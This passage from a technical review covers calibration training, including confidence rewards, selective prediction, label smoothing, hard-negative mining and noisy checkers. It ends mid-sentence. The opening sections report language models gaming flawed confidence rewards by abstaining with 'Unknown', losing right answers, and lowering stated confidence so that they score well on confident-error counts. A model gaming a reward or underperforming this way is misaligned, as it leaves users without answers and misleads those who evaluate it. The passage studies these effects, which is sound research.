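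If both relevant paragraphs are missing, "Not enough information" is true and may be more useful than a guess. Tan and colleagues don't say which reply a developer should want. But the model also lost right answers on the easy questions, which came with every paragraph needed to answer them.

These results show a model optimizing a badly designed reward, but they are not evidence that it hides a belief. A confidence of 0 in the answer "Unknown" is accurate because the grader always marks that answer wrong. Anyone who reads the responses or checks accuracy can also see the change. To give up mostly on the hard questions, a model needs some ability to recognize them. The researchers didn't probe the models' activations or make them guess after they had given up, so it is unclear how much the models still knew. Che and colleagues' abstaining model could still answer correctly when forced to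 respond.

### Why some flawed rewards did little damage

A reward that a model could game doesn't always lead to gaming. On BigMath, Qwen2.5-3B reached 67.1% accuracy with the Brier-2 reward and 67.4% with a correctness-only reward. On HotpotQA with all its paragraphs, the figures were 65.1% and 65.7%. But on DeepMath, the same model ended at 0.02% accuracy with Brier-2 and 42.4% with correctness only.

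Tan and colleagues don't explain the difference, but most of their results fit a simple pattern. The damage was small where the model could get more than half of the questions right, so that answering everything earned a positive reward on average, and large where it couldn't. The Log-1 results also fit. Log-1 lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by four points or less on BigMath and HotpotQA, where the accuracy it could reach was just above the 65% break-even point, but eliminated almost all of its accuracy on DeepMath. Qwen3-4B was good enough at DeepMath to get 69% right with Brier-2 and 79% with Log-1, and it abstained less than 1% of the time. (Its correctness-only run is a poor baseline because more than half of the responses had an invalid format.) This pattern resembles the race between improving and giving up that Bottman and Oblomkov describe.

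The pattern also means these models missed part of the available reward. Qwen2.5-3B got only 32% of the hard BigMath questions right, so under Brier-2 it should have given up on many of them, but it was as accurate on the hard questions as after ordinary training. If a model uses the same parameters for easy and hard questions, the net reward from the easy ones can keep it answering the hard ones.

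Gemma 4 is an exception. On HotpotQA-Modified, Log-1 left its accuracy at 42.0%, about the same as Brier-1's 41.9%, although both are well below Log-1's break-even point. Brier-2, which should be the safer of the two flawed rewards, cut accuracy to 29.8%. The paper reports one run per combination, so this may be chance.

### Rewards that resist gaming

Tan and colleagues also give a recipe for sound rewards. It starts from the kind of test that Kalai and colleagues proposed, with the penalty for a wrong answer set to t/(1 − t) so that the threshold for answering is t. Now imagine many such tests with different thresholds. By stating a confidence of c, the model enters its answer in every test with a threshold below c and abstains from the rest. If w(t) is the weight on the test with threshold t, the total reward is:

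$$f(c) = \int_0^c w(t)\,dt, \qquad g(c) = -\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt$$

With w(t) = 2(1 − t), this gives Brier-1. With w(t) = 1, it gives the Brier-log hybrid, f(c) = c and g(c) = c + log(1 − c). Such rewards resist gaming because a model whose answer is sure to be wrong can do no better than enter no tests and get zero reward, while an answer more likely to be correct can only add tests with positive expected reward. Apart from constants added to f and g, every reward that meets the weaker versions of the three conditions, which allow ties, has this form.

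Those constants matter in practice. Under Brier-1, an honest attempt at a question with a 5% chance of success earns only 0.0025 on average, which gives the model almost no reason to try. This may be why Qwen3-4B, trained with Brier-1, still abstained on 25% of the hard HotpotQA-Modified questions, about as often as before training (27%). Training only on correctness reduced abstention to 6%, and Brier-2 raised it to 53%. Che and colleagues strengthen the incentive to try by adding a larger constant for right answers than for wrong ones.

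The logarithmic rule can also be made safe by giving it less weight and limiting how low confidence can go. With a weight of about 0.19, it violates best effort only at confidences below 1/203, and the lowest confidence in these experiments was 1/202. Accuracy on HotpotQA-Modified was 41.9%, almost the same as with correctness only.

To make a model give up below a chosen confidence threshold, Tan and colleagues suggest shifting f and g by constants until they are equal at that threshold. But an honest attempt scores lowest where f equals g, so giving up remains the better choice for some distance above the threshold. If a developer shifts Brier-1 this way to get a threshold of 25%, giving up is the better choice until the chance of being right reaches 50%.

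Another solution is to keep the answers out of the optimization. Before reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues add a fine-tuning step that changes only the confidence stated in each response. They prove that, with their confidence targets, the best report under any strictly proper rule is the model's true chance of answering the question correctly. The proof assumes that responses appear in training as often as the model produces them. Balancing the examples changes those frequencies, so they checked separately that calibration stayed about the same.

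Evaluations need similar care. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a calibration test with four-choice questions, treats a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would give an advantage to models that refuse hard questions. This reduces that advantage but doesn't remove it. A refusal has an expected Brier score of 0.1875, compared with 0.25 for a calibrated attempt at a question with a 50% chance of success, so a ranking by Brier score alone would still favor refusing. Subtracting the Brier score from accuracy reverses the ranking, giving 0.25 for the attempt and 0.06 for the refusal.

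### From overconfident to underconfident rules

Rewards that meet all three conditions can still treat small errors in stated confidence differently. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Under Brier-1, stating 0.9 or 0.5 instead of 0.7 lowers the average reward by 0.04. Under the Brier-log hybrid, stating 0.9 lowers it by 0.13 and stating 0.5 lowers it by 0.05, so a model that is unsure of its chances should lean toward stating lower confidence. Tan and colleagues built two adjustable families of rewards around Brier-1. Overconfidence-k penalizes overstating confidence less than understating it, and Underconfidence-k penalizes overstating more. As k grows, Overconfidence-k approaches a reward for correctness only, and Underconfidence-k approaches the Brier-log hybrid.

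Under every rule here except the correctness-only one, a model gets its best average score by reporting the true probability. Any bias under those rules must therefore come from training that doesn't fully reach that optimum. The table gives average confidence minus accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B, so positive numbers mean overconfidence.

| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA | HotpotQA-Modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
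| Correctness only | +0.32 | +0.57 | +0.33 | +0.55 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | +0.18 | +0.08 | +0.33 | +0.23 |
| Overconfidence-4 | +0.04 | +0.01 | +0.13 | +0.01 |
| Brier-1 | +0.02 | −0.01 | +0.12 | +0.06 |
| Underconfidence-4 | −0.04 | −0.04 | +0.11 | +0.06 |
| Brier-log hybrid | +0.01 | −0.03 | +0.11 | +0.05 |

The two rules at the overconfident end leave the model more overconfident, as predicted. From Overconfidence-4 onward, the differences are small and don't follow a consistent order. Asymmetry may not be the main cause of the overconfidence at the top of the table. Overconfidence-1000 deducts only 0.004 when the model states 0.9 and the true chance is 0.7, so it does little to correct the model's initial overconfidence. At the other end, the harsher penalties on overstatement never made the model underconfident by more than 0.04 on average. So penalizing overconfidence more heavily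 doesn't automatically make a model underconfident across the board, provided that right answers still score higher when the model states higher confidence.

The harsher rules can still reduce accuracy. On DeepMath, the Brier-log hybrid reached only 26.4%, compared with 40.6% for Brier-1, even though it meets every condition. Tan and colleagues suggest that a heavy penalty on high confidence favors hesitant responses early in training, and that because these are less often right, the model has fewer right answers to learn from. The losses also look different from those under Brier-2. Compared with training on correctness alone, the model lost 38% of its right answers on easy questions, 43% on medium ones and 30% on hard ones, so it wasn't mainly avoiding the hard ones. The researchers didn't measure how often this model abstained. A fall in accuracy alone doesn't prove reward hacking, and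 a developer would need to know which questions the model had stopped getting right.

In several early training runs with Qwen2.5-3B on HotpotQA-Modified, average stated confidence settled near 0.1 and stayed there for hundreds of steps while accuracy kept improving. In one response from a Brier-1 run, the model correctly named a company, said the answer came directly from one of the sources, and then gave a confidence of 10 out of 100. Tan and colleagues think that the model had misread the scale as running from 0 to 10, and that the reward reinforced the mistake. That is plausible for Brier-1. Before this training, the model was right 28% of the time with an average confidence of 0.81, which would score about −0.23 per question, whereas stating 0.1 every time would score about +0.05. But it can't be the whole explanation, because one of the affected runs rewarded only correctness, so confidence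 had no effect on the reward.

The problem mostly disappeared when the researchers repeated the runs, and they left the faulty runs out of their main results. Those faulty runs would have scored very well on a count of confident errors, because an answer with a stated confidence of 10 out of 100 never counts as a confident error, however sure the written explanation sounds.

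## Whether right and wrong answers can still be told apart

When confident errors fall, researchers should first check discrimination, which is how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Recalibration should raise AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, or at least preserve it if the model already ranked its answers well. A uniform cut in confidence leaves AUROC unchanged, but an uneven cut can lower it.

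### Accepting only the confident answers

Discrimination is most directly useful in selective prediction, where a system accepts a model's confident answers and rejects the others or passes them to a person. Coverage is the share of answers the system accepts, and risk is the error rate among them. In the hundred-question example, accepting model (a)'s answers at a confidence of 0.8 or above gives 60% coverage and 10% risk. Model (b) states a confidence of 0.66 after every answer, so its risk averages 34% at any coverage. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average risk over all coverage levels, so lower is better. It is about 0.16 for model (a) and 0.34 for model (b), although both have an ECE of zero.

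In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested whether popular calibration methods help image classifiers with this task. They compared ordinary cross-entropy training with label smoothing, focal loss, mixup, a method that penalizes large logits, and one that penalizes differences between the outputs for images of the same class. Mixup trains a network on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportion. They trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with three runs each, and a smaller set on ImageNet, which has over 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

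The methods improved calibration. With a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, focal loss reduced ECE from 0.041 to 0.016, and mixup reduced it to 0.030. The table shows how AUROC changed, with output probability as the measure of confidence. The last column shows results for the researchers' own remedy, described below.

| Data | Network | Cross-entropy | Mixup | Focal loss | Label smoothing | Flat minima |
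|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 0.908 | 0.869 | 0.907 | 0.819 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 0.932 | 0.912 | 0.919 | 0.853 | 0.954 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 0.929 | 0.912 | 0.923 | 0.845 | 0.949 |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvMixer | 0.920 | 0.903 | 0.913 | 0.860 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 0.850 | 0.840 | 0.842 | 0.829 | 0.872 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.869 | 0.868 | 0.895 |
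| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | 0.865 | 0.863 | 0.856 | 0.853 | 0.878 |

Mixup, focal loss and label smoothing all have a lower AUROC than cross-entropy in every row, but the size of the drop varies widely. Label smoothing lowered AUROC by 0.06 to 0.09 on CIFAR-10. Focal loss never lowered it by more than 0.014, and the drop with ResNet-110 was much smaller than the variation between runs. Zhu and colleagues conclude that most calibration methods are useless or harmful for finding errors. Their evidence of harm is strong for label smoothing and much weaker for focal loss. The overall pattern was similar on ImageNet.

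With ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, label smoothing raised AURC from 0.010 to 0.025. Lower accuracy doesn't explain this, because the increase was just as large after the researchers subtracted the best AURC possible at each network's accuracy. The harm was mostly among the most confident answers. At a threshold that accepts 95% of the right answers, the network accepted 45% of the wrong ones with or without label smoothing. A user who rejects only the most doubtful answers would therefore notice little difference, but one who accepts only the most confident answers would see many more errors.

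Zhu and colleagues attribute the overlap to underconfidence in right answers. Mixup and label smoothing lowered ECE across all images but raised it on the correctly classified ones. Underconfidence can't be the whole explanation, because lowering confidence by the same amount on every answer would also make the right ones underconfident but wouldn't change AUROC. Confidence in right answers must also have fallen relative to confidence in wrong ones.

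### Why the ranking changes

With two classes, the ideal model under focal loss ranks its answers as a calibrated one would. With more classes, it still orders the classes correctly for each image, but it may not keep the order of the top probabilities across images, on which AUROC depends. For γ = 2, the formula of Charoenphakdee and colleagues converts an output of 0.70 into a true probability of 0.906 if one other class has the remaining 0.30, and 0.918 if nine classes share it equally. This difference is small, so larger changes in ranking probably come from training that doesn't reach the ideal solution.

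Label smoothing shows this more clearly, because its ideal output preserves the order across images exactly. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, point out that this holds only where the network fits the data well, and no network fits all images equally well. They compared the gradients of label smoothing and cross-entropy for the largest logit, which belongs to the class the network chooses. The difference is

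$$\epsilon\left(\eta - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

where ε is the smoothing factor, K is the number of classes and η is the true probability of the chosen class. A larger value means that label smoothing pushes the logit down harder. Suppose a network gives 0.9 to its chosen class on two images, but the true probability is 0.95 for one and 0.40 for the other. With ε = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the extra downward push is 0.095 on the first image and only 0.040 on the second. Label smoothing therefore lowers confidence most where the network is most likely to be right.

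Xia and colleagues tested this with two kinds of network on ImageNet and another on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in which the network labels every pixel. They changed only the amount of smoothing between runs. More smoothing made selective prediction worse, although it sometimes improved accuracy when the system accepted every answer. On ImageNet, a user who tolerated only 1% error would have had to reject nearly all answers from every network trained with label smoothing. In one street scene, both the cross-entropy network and the label-smoothing network mistook part of the sidewalk for road, but only the label-smoothing network was very confident.

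The logits still contained the information needed to find these errors. In networks trained with label smoothing, wrong predictions had a larger top logit than right ones with the same output probability. The researchers recovered most of the lost performance by dividing the logits by their overall size and using the largest result as the confidence score, which lowers the score when the top logit is large. This method did little for networks trained with cross-entropy, whose right and wrong predictions had similar top logits.

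### Why one temperature does less harm

Temperature scaling also lowers confidence, but it applies a single number to a trained network and leaves what the network has learned unchanged. With two classes, it can't change the order of the answers by confidence. The same is true of any adjustment to a language model's stated confidence that keeps higher values above lower ones.

With more than two classes, changing the temperature can reverse the order of two images ranked by confidence. Suppose the chosen class on one image leads a single rival by 2 logits and all other classes are negligible, while on another image it leads nine equal rivals by 4.5. The chosen classes have probabilities of 0.88 and 0.91 at a temperature of 1, but 0.73 and 0.51 at a temperature of 2. Such reversals seem to have little overall effect. Zhu and colleagues found that a temperature chosen on held-out images made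 failure prediction slightly worse, and that even the best temperature for the test images barely improved it.

This strengthens the advice of Roschewitz and colleagues to recalibrate after training instead of relying on special losses. A developer can remove a temperature later, but can't easily undo the effect of a training loss. But a single temperature doesn't improve discrimination either, and focal loss did raise AUROC in one of the language models described earlier.

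Ao and colleagues defend calibration against Zhu and colleagues' criticism, arguing that suitable methods can help find errors in some tasks. They give each class its own temperature, based on how overconfident or underconfident the network is about that class. Images assigned to different classes then get different corrections, which can improve the ranking of images by confidence. With ConvMixer on ImageNet, this reduced ECE to 0.008, compared with 0.089 for a single temperature and 0.174 with no correction. They also report better risk-coverage curves. Several of their recent networks, including ConvMixer, were underconfident before any correction, and a loss that lowered confidence further would have made the underconfidence worse.

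### Improving both measures

Zhu and colleagues noticed that late in training, accuracy on test images kept rising while AUROC fell, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would miss the problem. They reasoned that a network separates right answers from wrong ones better when small changes to its weights don't change its predictions. Their remedy is to train toward such a solution, called a flat minimum because the loss stays low around it, rather than to penalize confidence.

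Stochastic weight averaging and sharpness-aware minimization are two existing ways to find a flat minimum. The first averages the weights from several points during training. The second finds the small change in the weights that raises the loss most, then trains the network to keep the loss low even after that change. Combining them raised AUROC and lowered ECE for all eight pairings of network and CIFAR dataset. With ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, AUROC rose from 0.908 to 0.938 and ECE fell from 0.041 to 0.005. Confidence fell on wrong answers but stayed about the same on right ones, as it should with recalibration.

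Correctness ranking loss, an earlier method, also improved both measures. It trains a network to be more confident about images that it has classified correctly more often during training. In Zhu and colleagues' tests with ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, it reached an AUROC of 0.929 and an ECE of 0.017. So calibration can improve without worsening discrimination.

Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration*, propose training for the two goals in separate stages. Their method, RefCal, first trains a network to give images of the same class similar internal features and images of different classes dissimilar ones. It then freezes those features and trains only a final layer, using an existing calibration method. The table shows results for ResNet-50 on a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes have far fewer images than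 others.

| Calibration method | Accuracy, without → with RefCal | AUC, without → with RefCal | ECE, without → with RefCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (cross-entropy) | 47.6% → 58.5% | 0.940 → 0.962 | 0.217 → 0.138 |
| Label smoothing | 47.8% → 58.9% | 0.921 → 0.967 | 0.092 → 0.088 |
| Mixup | 52.9% → 56.4% | 0.958 → 0.964 | 0.061 → 0.188 |

Across this dataset and ordinary CIFAR-100, RefCal lowered ECE in 16 of 20 comparisons. The four exceptions were mixup and a variant of label smoothing, each on both datasets. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues acknowledge that their first stage doesn't combine well with every calibration method.

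It is less clear that RefCal helps separate right answers from wrong ones. The paper introduces AUC as a comparison of correct and incorrect predictions, but later describes it as a measure of how well the network separates the classes. The second meaning is probably the one used, because the cross-entropy network has an AUC of 0.983 on ordinary CIFAR-100, while Zhu and colleagues measured right-versus-wrong AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.88 on the same data. The gains in accuracy are large, and confidence plots for one pair of networks show right and wrong predictions further apart, but the AUC figures may be weak evidence about selective prediction.

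### What carries over to unfamiliar data

Label smoothing does more harm when the test data differ from the training data. Xia and colleagues mixed ImageNet photographs with sketches of the same classes, which their networks had not trained on, and accepted the most confident 10% of predictions. With cross-entropy, 1.2% of the accepted predictions on photographs were wrong, and 6.4% of those on sketches. With a smoothing factor of 0.3, these rates rose to 3.8% and 27.4%, even though accuracy over all the images improved. The accepted predictions also included about twice as many sketches, 2,362 instead of 1,148.

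When Zhu and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on images with 15 kinds of corruption, seeking flat minima still raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.05, depending on the network. RefCal's results were less consistent. On CIFAR-100 images with added noise, it raised accuracy from plain cross-entropy's 24.8% to 33.0%, but it worsened ECE for four of ten calibration methods.

Another approach is to penalize a model's confidence on unusual inputs during training. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Penalizing Confident Predictions on Largely Perturbed Inputs Does Not Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, did this with BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that answered questions by selecting words from a passage. They damaged the text by deleting function words such as "the", deleting the question, or shuffling the words or sentences. Without the penalty, the models often answered correctly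 and confidently even when people could not. With function words deleted, BERT scored 54 and people scored 28 on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer that runs from 0 to 100.

The penalty rewarded high entropy on the damaged text. It usually worked for the type of damage used in training, without hurting performance on normal text, but it often didn't transfer to other types. When the researchers trained BERT only on deleted questions, entropy on those inputs reached its maximum of 11.9. On text with missing function words, entropy was 3.7, barely above the 3.4 of a model trained without the penalty, so BERT had learned to recognize one type of damage rather than to doubt its answers more generally.

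Training on all four types at once made RoBERTa uncertain about all of them, but its F1 score on five other datasets of natural questions stayed about the same or fell, with the largest drop, from 61.8 to 25.3, on Natural Questions. Applying the penalty to shuffled sentences alone reduced that score to 17.5, probably because the model treated many ordinary passages as shuffled. Neither model improved on passages with misleading sentences added. The study measured answer quality, not AUROC, so it doesn't show whether confidence became better at identifying natural mistakes. It does show that a model can learn to have low confidence on particular inputs, and that this can make its answers to other inputs worse.

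### Selective prediction after reinforcement learning

The evidence for language models is more favorable. RLCR, for example, raised AUROC on unfamiliar datasets as well as familiar ones.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) separates the two effects in a 7-billion-parameter language model that acts as an agent, carrying out tasks in several steps. Training with four different calibration rewards lowered its average confidence from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16. The success rate over all steps was only 0.057, so much of the improvement in ECE came from learning that success was rare. But all four rewards also raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.10 early in the tasks, which learning the average success rate can't explain. The practical benefit is less certain. With one reward, success among the most confident 10% of early cases rose by 8 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran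 from 0 to 18.5.

A model also needs enough different confidence values for a user to choose a useful threshold. If it uses only a few, like the RLCR model that Wang and colleagues trained, the user has to accept or reject all the answers that share a value together. Wang and colleagues added a fine-tuning step that improved discrimination with all five training methods they tried, and they also report better selective prediction.

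Stated confidence may not be the best signal for telling right answers from wrong ones. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes a reward based on how much a model's sampled answers agree in meaning, and uses that agreement to measure confidence. The method had the best selective prediction in 22 of 24 comparisons. The strongest alternative was a model trained only for correctness, not RLCR. However, the paper measured confidence by agreement among samples for the correctness-only model and by stated confidence for RLCR. Its advantage over RLCR may therefore come from sampling several answers, which takes more compute, so the comparison doesn't show that RLCR made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart.

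*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) argues that neither correctness rewards nor RLCR is enough to improve selective prediction, and builds a reward on AURC instead. Using AURC directly would penalize wrong answers according to their place in the confidence ranking but give right answers no signal of their own, so a lucky guess would again count the same as a right answer given with high confidence.

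## Which mistakes the training signal contains

A penalty on confident errors can act only on errors that occur during training, so its effect depends partly on which errors those are. Developers often choose them deliberately. In hard-negative mining, they collect the wrong answers that a model scores highest and train on those more often. *Class Rectification Hard Mining for Imbalanced Deep Learning* (Dong, Gong and Zhu, 2017) defines a hard negative for a class as an image from another class that still gets a high score for this one, which is a confident error if the score is high enough.

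### From face detectors to language models

*Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) traces the method to the face detectors that Sung and Poggio trained in the mid-1990s. A detector that scans a whole image may encounter 100,000 pieces of background for every object. Sung and Poggio started with all the faces and a small random sample of background. They trained the detector, ran it on more images, added its false alarms to the training set, and trained it again.

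Shrivastava and colleagues repeat the selection at every training step. They calculate the loss for about 4,000 regions from two images, then train the network on only the 128 with the highest loss, skipping near-duplicates. With one network, this raised mean average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, by 2.4 points over the usual way of choosing regions. Focal loss is a less strict version of the same idea because it keeps every example.

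With language models, the mistakes can come from the model itself. For example, *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025) describes sampling several solutions to each math problem and using an automatic checker to pick out wrong ones that are nearly right. The model then learns from pairs of good and bad solutions by direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

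Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own errors. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) removed right answers from the training signal, so the model learned only from penalties on wrong ones. Qwen3-4B still reached 94.0% on a competition mathematics test, compared with 93.9% for GRPO, which uses both right and wrong answers.

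### Errors that appear only on new data

A model that fits its training data makes few mistakes there, so a penalty on confident errors rarely applies. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues, 2022) tracks an image network as it learns to tell cars from trucks using 10,000 synthetic images. Early in training, ECE was below 0.05 on both the training images and new ones, although the network misclassified more than 20% of the new ones. By the end of training, the error rate and ECE were both close to zero on the training images. On new images, the error rate had fallen, but ECE had risen until it nearly equaled the error rate.

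Across several kinds of network, Carrell and colleagues found that the difference in expected calibration error (ECE) between training and test data never exceeded the difference in error rate. They present this as a regularity with exceptions, not as a theorem. The two differences are equal when a network is certain of every answer, because the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is then its error rate. Every mistake such a network makes on new data is a confident error, and the training set contains none of these mistakes.

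More data improved calibration. A network trained on a million images, using each one once, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.05 or less throughout training. A developer with less data could apply the penalty to examples held out from ordinary training, though the network will eventually fit those too.

Reinforcement learning avoids part of the problem because the model writes new responses each time, but the questions still repeat. Zhu, Xia and colleagues tracked the share of training questions that the model answered correctly in all eight attempts. It rose under every method, and fastest when training reinforced only right answers. When all eight answers are right, there are no errors to penalize, even if the model would be confidently wrong about similar questions it hasn't trained on.

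### How oversampling changes the odds

Suppose that a developer finds enough errors but shows each of them k times as often as it naturally occurs. A model trained with a proper scoring rule then learns the frequencies in the altered data. If an answer has a true chance p of being right, the best confidence to report becomes:

$$p' = \frac{p}{p + k(1-p)}$$

With k = 5, a true 90% becomes 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 64%, and a true 30% becomes 8%. In the hundred-question example, a model that could tell easy questions from hard ones would report 0.64 and 0.08 instead of 0.90 and 0.30. It would have no confident errors above 0.8, but its ECE would be 0.24, all of it from underconfidence. AUROC would stay at 0.82, because the formula preserves the order of the answers. The developer can therefore undo the damage by solving for p:

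$$p = \frac{k\,p'}{k\,p' + 1 - p'}$$

This correction works only if the developer oversamples all errors equally, which hard-negative mining does not do. Suppose it repeats errors five times, but only when the model's current confidence is above 0.8. If an answer has a 90% chance of being correct, training pulls confidence down toward 0.64 while it is above 0.8, and up toward 0.90 once it is below. Confidence therefore settles at about 0.8. The same happens for every true chance between 80% and 95%, so the model no longer distinguishes among those answers, and no formula can recover the difference from its confidence.

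Good evidence of the simpler effect comes from classifiers that predict rare outcomes, such as a disease. Developers often balance the training data by repeating rare cases, dropping common ones, or creating artificial rare cases with SMOTE. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews research on these methods. In experiments by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, all three made logistic regression strongly overestimate the chance of the rare outcome, without improving AUROC. They helped the models catch more of the rare cases, but lowering the decision threshold did too, without changing the probabilities. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), which tests these methods on clinical predictions, cites later work in which other kinds of model made the same overestimates, and standard recalibration couldn't always correct them.

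*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) helps explain why. In models built from many decision trees, oversampling the rare class more heavily made calibration steadily worse. A formula like the one above corrected for dropping common cases but not for SMOTE, which changes what the rare cases look like as well as their number. Mined errors also differ from ordinary errors, so a developer who uses them should expect to recalibrate on untouched data.

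### Wrong labels among the hard examples

A confident answer that disagrees with its label may be right, because some labels are wrong. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) describes several methods for finding wrong labels, one of which looks for training examples with a high loss. Shrivastava and colleagues' mining method also selects examples with a high loss.

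Even when few labels are wrong, mislabeled examples can make up most of the mined examples. Suppose a classifier classifies 97% of 10,000 examples correctly, and 2% of the labels are wrong. The classifier makes 300 real mistakes, and the labels wrongly mark about 194 of its right answers as mistakes. If it is highly confident in half of its real mistakes and 90% of its right answers, mining for confident errors will collect about 150 real mistakes and 175 right answers. More than half of the penalties would be for justified confidence, and that share would grow as the classifier improved.

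Research on search engines has dealt with this problem for years. A search model learns from passages marked as relevant to a query, and developers treat highly ranked passages without that mark as hard negatives. Many of these passages are relevant but were never labeled. The survey *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026) observes that training on them as negatives "punishes the model for correct predictions", and *ARHN* (2026) adds that drawing them repeatedly produces conflicting gradients. One remedy is to check the hard negatives with a slower, more accurate model and drop the doubtful ones. The survey reports that removing false negatives raised a retrieval score on Natural Questions from 81.9 to 84.1. *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* (2025) uses a language model to find such passages and relabels them as relevant instead of dropping them.

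Wrong labels are difficult to distinguish from hard examples. Chibane and colleagues illustrate this with two classes, one nine times as large as the other, and five wrong labels in each. The ten examples their detector ranked least trustworthy all came from the smaller class, where the underlying model was underconfident. After they calibrated that model on separate data, the detector flagged examples from both classes. Calibration also improved detection on a benchmark of 19 datasets. A developer might therefore do better to calibrate a model before mining its errors than to rely on mining to calibrate it.

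In reinforcement learning, a program or another model checks the answers, and it can be wrong too. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a checker by the share of wrong answers it accepts, ρ⁺, and the share of right answers it rejects, ρ⁻. A proper scoring rule teaches the model its chance of being marked right, which is:

$$p_{\mathrm{marked}} = \rho^{+} + (1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-})\,p$$

If the checker accepts 2% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, a true accuracy of 95% is measured as 86%. Showing the answers marked wrong five times too often would lower it to 54%. The factor in parentheses also determines how much of the training signal remains in GRPO.

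*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats checker errors as often fixable and wrong reference answers, which tend to be systematic, as the greater concern. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) divides wrong reference answers by whether the model ever produces them. When it does, training reinforces the wrong answer. Otherwise, every response is marked wrong, and the model learns nothing from the question under GRPO with a plain right-or-wrong reward.

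### How penalizing an unlikely error raises the top answer

Even a correctly labeled error can cause trouble if the model already gives it a low probability. Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland call this the squeezing effect, and Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, explains how it arises. A model turns its logits z into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

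Ren analyzes a simplified model in which training changes only the last layer. A step of size η against answer y lowers that answer's logit by η(1 − p_y) and raises every other logit by η times its own probability. The most probable of the other answers therefore gets the largest increase. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and training takes one step with η = 1:

| Penalized answer | Changes in the logits | New probabilities |
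|---|---|---|
| The one at 0.70 | −0.3, +0.2, +0.1 | 0.59, 0.28, 0.13 |
| The one at 0.10 | +0.7, +0.2, −0.9 | 0.83, 0.14, 0.02 |

Penalizing the top answer works as intended. Penalizing the least likely answer raises the top answer's probability from 0.70 to 0.83, whether or not that answer is right, and lowers the middle answer's. Ren proves that the penalized answer always loses probability and that the most likely of the others always gains. The effect tends to be stronger when the model already heavily favors one answer or when the penalized answer is less likely.

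The choice of errors can thus determine whether a penalty reduces or increases overconfidence. Suppose the middle answer is right and the other two are wrong. If a developer penalizes each error on a fixed list once, the combined step changes the probabilities to 0.75, 0.22 and 0.03, so the confident error becomes more likely despite the penalty. If the model instead generates the errors, and the developer penalizes each in proportion to how often it appears, the probabilities become 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10. Hard-negative mining has an advantage here because it concentrates on the errors that are safest to penalize. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle images and text, likewise attributes squeezing to "easy" negatives, which the model already rejects.

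Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *GRADIENT-GATED DPO*, measured the effect in Pythia-410M, a small language model, using a fixed set of preferred and rejected responses. DPO lowered the log-probability of the rejected responses by 26.35 and that of the preferred ones by 11.90. This widened the gap between them, as intended, but the log-probability of the model's most likely outputs rose by 5.85. When Mouiche and Bahi weakened the penalty on rejected responses that were already improbable, the log-probability of the preferred responses rose by about 1.2 instead of falling.

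It is less clear how much squeezing matters when a model trains on its own samples. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, blame squeezing for the loss of variety in reinforcement learning on mathematics. They measured variety with Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right, and found that Pass@128 did not keep rising during training. But their training also reinforced right answers, which can reduce variety without squeezing.

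Zhu, Xia and colleagues found that the entropy of a model's outputs stayed close to its original level when they trained only on wrong answers, but fell quickly when they trained only on right ones. This fits the arithmetic above, since a model's own samples are mostly its likely answers. Squeezing is probably a greater danger with stored errors than with fresh ones.

### ACE: penalizing errors that have become more likely

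Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction*, apply an extra penalty to some of a model's sampled errors. Their method, ACE (asymmetric confidence-aware error penalty), compares the probability π of a wrong response y to question x with its probability π_ref under the model as it was before training:

$$c = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

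ACE then multiplies the ordinary GRPO penalty by 1 + α Softplus(c), where Softplus(c) = log(1 + e^c) and α is normally 1. Softplus is close to zero when c is very negative and close to c when c is large. Right responses keep their usual reward. The paper distinguishes three kinds of error:

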